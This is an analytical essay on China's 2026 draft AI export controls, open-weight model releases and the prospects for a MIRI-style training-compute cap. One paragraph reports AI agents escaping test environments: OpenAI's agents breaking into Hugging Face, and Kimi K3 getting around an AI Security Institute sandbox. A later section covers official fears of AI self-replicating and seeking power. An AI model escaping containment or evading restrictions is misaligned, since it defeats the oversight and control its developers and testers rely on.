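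| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4T | Aug 2026 | Over the size threshold, but exempt because already public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | Nov 2026 | Over the size threshold and published under the temporary registration rule |
| GLM-5.5 | About 3T, as planned | Delayed | Registration if published before the final rules, an automatic licence after |

These rules govern the transfer of technology out of China, so a company may still build a model that crosses a threshold. A Chinese company could use 10^27 operations to train a model on core data, run it on 100,000 chips and give it to the army without breaking any of the rules. They restrict release rather than capability, even though the ministries measure models by training computation, as a capability cap might.

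### Why is it easier to publish a model than to sell it privately?

A ministry spokesperson said in a set of published answers that the controls depend mainly on whether restricted technology leaves China. When a foreign customer uses a Chinese model through an API, an app or a website, the weights stay on the company's computers and only the model's output is sent abroad, so the ministry does not count this as an export of the model.

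Installing a restricted model in a foreign customer's own data centre does count, because the weights leave the company's hands. If the company installs it in its own cloud abroad, it can get an automatic licence, because the ministry thinks the risk there is relatively easy to control.

Technology that companies have already published is exempt because nobody can recall it, so a licence would burden the developer without keeping the model from anyone. American officials reasoned similarly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, also with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was to take effect, and Cheung and Wang point out that Washington has not replaced it.

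Under the American rule, a company could avoid the licence by publishing its model, but the Chinese draft requires a licence to publish a new restricted model. That licence would be automatic, and the ministry promises that companies will generally be able to export as soon as they report. The ministry says the aim is to support an open-source ecosystem.

This produces a strange ranking of the ways to take a powerful model abroad:

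- Selling access through an API needs no licence.
- Publishing the weights to the whole world needs an automatic one.
- Giving the weights privately to a single foreign customer needs a full licence, which the ministry can refuse.

A private customer can be identified and could sign a contract promising not to pass the model on, while a public release makes the model available to anyone with enough chips to run it, including criminals. If the ministry had cared only about misuse, it would presumably have reversed its ranking and treated public release as the greater concern.

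The ranking also gives companies a reason to keep publishing weights. A start-up that lacks chips could license a closed model to foreign hosts, as Anthropic does with Amazon and Google, but under these rules it would have to apply for permission each time, so publishing the weights would be quicker. A company with plenty of chips can avoid the permission process by selling access through an API. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max through an API on 16 November, the day after comments on the draft closed, though it had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

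The other exports that qualify for automatic licences show that the ministry was listening to Chinese AI companies. They include running computing centres abroad, sending chip designs to foreign factories, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The companies need several of these because they are short of chips at home. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft reflects many of the concerns companies raised, and that officials kept adjusting the technical limits as the industry changed. The lawyers now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

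### How the registration has worked

The licences will start only when the ministries publish a final catalogue. Until then, under a temporary measure in force since 16 October, anyone who exports a listed technology must first register it on a ministry website. The measure covers licensing a technology for use abroad as well as selling it outright, and applies to exports already under way.

The exporter fills in a form with details of itself and the recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The form is evidently meant for ordinary deals, since an open release is free and has no particular recipient or country. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

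DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the process for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The evidence for DeepSeek's registration is a Yuyuan Tantian post on 22 October, which did not name the models. Stan reported that neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters.

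Some headlines described the two companies as cleared or approved, which makes the process sound stricter than it is. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not provide for the ministry to refuse a registration. The episode shows that companies regard publishing weights as an export they have to report, and that the government wanted people to know the first registrations had gone smoothly. A separate post from the same account said that internet users overseas were urging other Chinese open-source developers to follow.

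Kimi K3.1 Pro was a more interesting case because it was clearly over the size threshold and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, after the rule took effect. Moonshot had launched the model a week after the announcement and promised the weights for that date, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered the model. On a plain reading of the rule, it should have. Moonshot might argue that K3.1 Pro is mostly K3, which was already public, with more post-training. The ministry lets the exporter make that judgement first. If Moonshot did register, the process caused no visible delay.

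Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, as China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) also noted. The limits fit the ministry's concern about malicious code, but American pressure over the hacking abilities of Chinese models gave Moonshot a reason too. The company must have planned the limits before it saw the October announcement, though perhaps not before the consultations.

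The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December 2026, so the registration rule probably still applies and the licences are probably still a proposal. The thresholds could also change. The spokesperson promised to keep adjusting the catalogue and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, and a limit of 2 trillion parameters may look low within a year.

### What are the controls for?

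One explanation is that China now has technology worth protecting. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that the country used to rely on imported technology and now exports it as well, so it has to stop core technologies from leaving. The rest of the list supports this explanation. For example, it restricts the engineering of polysilicon plants that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year on a single line. The only obvious reason to do so is to keep a Chinese lead, although the ministry also cites the use of solar technology in defence and space. The controls on chip design and large computing clusters fit too, but the automatic licence for publishing weights does not, because the weights of a leading model are among the most valuable things a Chinese AI company owns. Perhaps officials think the know-how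 is worth more than the weights, or that companies gain more from being open than the country loses.

The ministry puts security first in its explanation. It says that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and that AI must remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos has worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions. The worry is probably sincere, because the ministries would ban exports of the most dangerous tools outright. But although Chen Bing wanted a security assessment for frontier technology, the ministries have not proposed testing a general model for hacking ability before its developer publishes it. They have proposed a form that companies can file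 on the day of publication.

The controls are harder to explain as leverage against Washington. The spokesperson said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country, though a ministry would likely say that either way. The United States could lose future Chinese models, but it has better ones of its own, and the draft would not take away the open models that American companies already use. The timing doesn't suggest a threat either, since AsiaOne notes that the two governments had set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents only the month before.

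The controls may give China more influence over poorer countries. The ministry promised extra help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for training, technology sharing and rule-making. This is a partial version of the preferential access that Kotasthane and colleagues predicted. Better terms for members of a Chinese-led organisation are also at least a small step towards the American practice of sorting countries by how much Washington trusts them, though Yuyuan Tantian says China did not take that approach.

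Catherine Thorbecke offers the most convincing explanation in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. This explains why the ministries want to require a licence for every powerful new open release but intend to grant it at once, which the other explanations struggle to account for. Automatic licences don't block any releases today, but through them the government learns what companies are about to publish, and companies get used to asking for permission.

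It would also make a later restriction much easier. Before October, a ministry that wanted to stop a release would have had to pressure the company informally or find another law to use. Once the catalogue is final, the ministry could stop granting a category of licences automatically, for one threshold or one type of ability, and leave every other release alone. Moonshot released its weights on the date it had announced, 4 November. If a later release were stopped, foreign users might at first notice only that a Chinese company had missed its announced date.

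## Could China publish weights and still accept a cap on frontier AI?

China could do both, depending on what the cap limited. If the cap limited the computation used to train a model, China could still publish the weights of any model under that limit. A ban on releasing strong models would rule out publishing their weights, and limits on how people use a model are very hard to enforce once its weights are public. But the main obstacles to a cap have little to do with open weights. No serving Chinese official appears to have said that China would accept a limit on how capable AI may become, and in September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down.

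### Limits on training, release and use

| What the cap limits | Example | Does publishing weights conflict with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody may train a model with more than a set number of operations | No, if the model is under the ceiling |
| Release | Nobody may publish or transfer a model above a certain level | Yes, above that level |
| Use | Companies must block dangerous requests, or may run strong models only in supervised data centres | Not in principle, but anyone with a copy can ignore the limit |

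A training cap applies before a model exists, so a company that stays under it complies whether or not it publishes the weights. Limits on use are harder to enforce when weights are public. The developer of a closed model controls the computers that run it, but with public weights a government has to find and supervise everyone who runs a copy.

If governments agreed today on a training cap above every model already published, developcould go on publishing models up to that cap. If the cap were below some published models, nobody could recall the copies, but governments could still stop anyone from training a larger model. Past releases therefore don't make a cap pointless, unless one of the published models can already do catastrophic harm. In that case, governments would also have to control who runs it.

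### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a grave threat to human survival, has written a draft treaty that deals with this problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would have preferred to limit what models can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of operations used in training:

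- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the training run in advance, show inspectors its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22, a developer needs no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can do this much training in about a week.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to post-train a model that existed before the agreement.

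The last rule is mainly a response to open weights. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and published the weights of many of them. They accept that governments can't feasibly stop people from using these models, but they think governments can prevent large improvements. The article that limits training does not forbid a company from publishing a new model that the inspectors have approved.

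Countries have previously agreed to ceilings below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. But a government can't scrap a model that people have copied, so the draft treaty is stricter about new models than about old ones.

The hardware rules would affect open models more than the training rules would. Any group of connected chips with more computing power or fast memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory and Kimi K3 needs about 1,400, so nobody could run it at normal speed on unmonitored chips. DeepSeek V3 would fit, because it needs 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

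This would remove one of the main benefits of open weights for the Chinese state. Chinese scholars value them partly because a ministry or an army can run the model offline on classified material. Under the draft, a ministry could use K3 this way only on chips that foreign inspectors could physically reach. Beijing would probably find that harder to accept than any rule about publishing.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could do with 10^24 operations what had once taken

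3^4 × 10^24 = 81 × 10^24 ≈ 8 × 10^25 operations.

Chinese developers often publish their methods along with their weights, so the draft conflicts more directly with their openness about research than with their open weights.

### Which Chinese models are over the line?

According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for R1, so both are over the limit. Other models can be checked with the rule that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. The table shows how many tokens of text each model would need to train on to reach 10^24 operations. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion.

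| Model | Active parameters | Text needed to reach 10^24 operations | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 7B | 24 trillion tokens | Almost certainly not |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37B | 4.5 trillion | Yes, about three times over |
| Kimi K2 | 32B | 5.2 trillion | Almost certainly |
| GLM-5 | 40B | 4.2 trillion | Almost certainly |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3B | 56 trillion | Probably not |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49B | 3.4 trillion | Almost certainly |
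| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 95B | 1.8 trillion | Almost certainly |
| Kimi K3 | 104B | 1.6 trillion | Almost certainly |

To stay under the draft's limit, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about a ninth as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, which is very unlikely for a model meant to compete with the best. So the draft would have prohibited nearly all the flagship models that Chinese companies have published since December 2024. It would also have prohibited the leading American models.

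Chinese companies could observe even this very strict cap and keep publishing most small models, although inspectors would have to approve the larger training runs. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches the limit at about 17 trillion training tokens, slightly more than V3 used, and models with fewer parameters account for most downloads of open models.

A higher cap would restrict China much less. If it were set at 10^26 operations, the figure in the draft export rules of October 2026, K3 itself might fall under it. Chinese companies could then accept the cap and keep publishing their best models for some time. China's willingness to sign probably depends much more on the level of the cap and on the inspections than on its attachment to open weights.

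### Why open releases don't rule out a cap

Beijing has the power to stop releases and has never promised not to use it. Webster points out that an important Chinese regulation on generative AI directs the state to give development and security "equal emphasis". Officials who wanted to restrict a model could already cite this legal principle, though it doesn't settle which should take priority when the two conflict.

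China also has a reason to wait. It is behind the United States, so its officials may expect any extraordinary danger to appear in American models first. If so, Beijing's tolerance of K3 is weak evidence about whether it would accept a cap later.

Chinese officials seem to watch American models closely. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes an article that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published on 13 September. Chen warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A month later, the ministries proposed banning exports of AI tools that write malicious code. The sequence fits the idea that China reacts to dangers it first sees abroad, though work on the rules had already begun when Chen wrote.

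A country with far less computing power than its rival might also gain from a cap that held both to the same limit.

### What might make Beijing stop a release?

In August 2026, Webster considered several events that might turn Beijing against open releases. He generally expected officials to act only when a risk they couldn't reduce outweighed the economic and reputational benefits.

Webster doubts the common suggestion that the Communist Party will ban open models once they help dissidents to organise. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of Chinese people must use platforms that verify identities and monitor what people write. Developers also train some political discipline into the models, and the most capable ones can need hardware worth millions of dollars. A movement strong enough to overcome the state's surveillance and policing would threaten the party whether or not it used AI.

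Webster finds a threat of cyber attacks on China more plausible, but it is hard to say how capable a model would have to be to pose one. China was already vulnerable to sabotage and espionage, so a better hacking model would add to an existing problem. Mythos found old flaws in widely used software with the help of skilled security researchers and Anthropic's computing power. An open Chinese model would change the danger to China only if somebody already had the skill, hardware and motive to attack it and needed only a better model. Beijing might also worry about its reputation. If criminals used a Chinese model to cause a catastrophe, Webster expects recriminations like those China faced over Covid.

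Biological and chemical weapons are another possibility. Webster thinks even a safe laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might capture leaders' imaginations. Instead of banning publication, they could require developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data or teach the model to refuse certain requests, and they might consider that enough. Leaving out the data is more promising, because tests of Moonshot's models have shown that refusals are a weak defence for open weights.

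Webster also cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who has suggested that a major AI incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced releases. Even then, the government might let companies keep publishing weaker models.

Most of these events would justify restricting releases but not capping training, because Beijing could keep a dangerous model's weights from hackers and terrorists while still building stronger models. Keeping the weights private would help much less if a model escaped its developer's control, because the danger would start inside the company. Such an incident would give Beijing a reason to limit what companies build, which none of the other events clearly would.

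Webster doubts that people should spend so much time asking when Beijing will reverse its policy. He recalls a professor who compared American scholars' long wait for China to become democratic to waiting for Godot, the character in Beckett's play who never arrives. The professor advised studying how Chinese politics works rather than why it fails to match a foreign theory. The warning applies equally to people who assume that China's leaders will eventually share the fears of Western AI safety researchers and to people who think only a secret race could explain every open release.

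### Why open weights would make a cap harder to keep

Published models give many people a starting point for further training. Moonshot turned K3 into K3.1 Pro mostly by post-training it, and anyone else with enough chips could try something similar. Under MIRI's draft, the limit of 10^23 operations would allow them to post-train K3 on about

10^23 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 billion tokens.

This is only about 1% of the text V3 was trained on, but good post-training doesn't necessarily need much text. Someone could also break the limit using unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks to perform 10^23 operations. K3 would not fit in their memory, but many smaller open models would, and those would be the hardest to protect from illegal improvement.

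Open releases would increase the number of possible violators, so inspectors would have to consider everyone who owned a large cluster of chips instead of concentrating on a few companies. The method of catching violators would stay the same under MIRI's plan, which monitors the chips themselves and so doesn't depend on knowing who has the weights.

Chinese companies and their foreign customers also have an interest in continued releases. Moonshot wants a share of what outside hosts earn from K3, and American companies have built products on Qwen. A ban on publishing would hurt them a lot, but they would have less reason to oppose a training cap, because the best published models would stay competitive for longer if nobody could train a larger one. A training cap would most hurt companies whose investors are paying for the next generation of models, such as Z.ai, which plans to develop models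 that train themselves.

The October export rules also don't show that Beijing would accept limits at home, since many governments control exports of technologies they are eager to develop. Ministries that already classify models by training computation would find a cap easier to administer, but that does little to make a cap more likely.

The plan to wait for a warning from America could fail as well. K3.1 Pro's weights trailed the closed models by only 64 days, whereas the commerce ministry produced a draft of the export rules about 100 days after its talks with companies in early July 2026. An emergency order to a single company would be much faster, but officials would first have to recognise the danger and agree that it applied to the Chinese model. They might not even hear about it, because American companies test some models privately for months and might not disclose everything that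 went wrong.

Events in the summer of 2026 tested this on a small scale. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Moonshot still published K3's weights on 27 July, after the news was public. In August, according to The Straits Times, K3 itself got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Beijing may have judged, perhaps correctly, that K3 was too weak for this to matter much. But an American model had already shown a similar problem, and by the time K3 did, nobody could withdraw its weights.

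### What officials have said about losing control

Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control since at least September 2024. In a safety framework released under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, they said that future AI might acquire resources by itself, replicate, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with people for control. In an expanded version a year later, they added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and they adopted a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The internet regulator later published an expert interpretation on its website that connected the principle with threats to human survival.

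Some of this has reached the rules for companies. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks and say developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, while users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law.

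These documents are good evidence that the authorities take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it. They call for companies to monitor AI, intervene when it misbehaves and recover afterwards, but not for anyone to stop making it more capable.

Some of the official worry is about political control. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen's article listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. More censorship might ease that worry without limiting AI's power.

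### The exchanges with the United States

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He wanted all countries to promote "open and inclusive" development. His remarks were plainly unfriendly to the proposal, but he did not discuss whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to the United States.

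Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, explained the hostility by quoting experts who thought Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to hold China back. *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, was milder and argued that the real question was how to develop and govern AI effectively. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it regards AI as essential to its sovereignty. The same article noted that Beijing had just released its own updated risk framework.

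Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but neither government had agreed to negotiate about superintelligence as MIRI or Alibaba's Eddie Wu uses the word. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and quotes the Chinese government calling the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Still, MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty begins with measures to build confidence and increase transparency, and an incident channel could be one of them.

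Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention a limit on capability. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for coordination with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

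The next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs recorded. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this either. If Bessent was right, the agreement extends an earlier understanding between the two governments that humans should control decisions about nuclear weapons.

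Human control and a cap on capability are separate commitments. An army could run the most powerful model ever built and still have an officer approve every strike, or it could observe a strict training cap and let a small AI system choose targets by itself. Someone who promises human control is also committed to a cap only if they believe that people couldn't control an AI above a certain level. Xi has not publicly said that human control requires a cap, although his statements are consistent with that view.

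China's readiness to accept a cap is untested because the US government has not offered one. Amodei runs a company and cannot make that offer on the government's behalf, and Trump opposes strong regulation. According to Xinhua's report on the export proposals, China's commerce ministry said in October that the country wanted to work with others, on the basis of mutual respect and equality, against the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. That statement leaves room for negotiation but falls well short of an offer to limit training.

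### Who in China has endorsed or rejected a cap?

Several prominent Chinese scientists have supported a cap on frontier AI. In October 2025, researchers and public figures around the world called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported that the signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed the call with a People's Daily commentator in an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry" (China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026)). Zeng had signed an earlier letter asking for a pause in training giant models, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

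Yao and Zeng have some access to the government. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions founded in 2025 to represent the country abroad and advise the government. A third leader, Xue Lan, is an important outside adviser to the State Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the association's claim to have government support credible, but said the exact relationship was unclear. The scientists signed the letters as individuals, so their signatures show that a respected Chinese expert can publicly support a ban, but not that the leadership agrees. MIRI collected these statements to argue that a treaty is possible, so its list leaves out opposing statements.

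Gao Wen, who praised DeepSeek's openness in *Qiushi* in 2025, is one of the opponents. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, he rejected the American calls to slow down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying "Development is paramount." He thought regulation should make AI systems trustworthy, not hold the technology back "simply because of one concern or another". Gao was responding to the heads of American companies and not to a treaty that would bind both countries, but his objection would apply to almost any cap.
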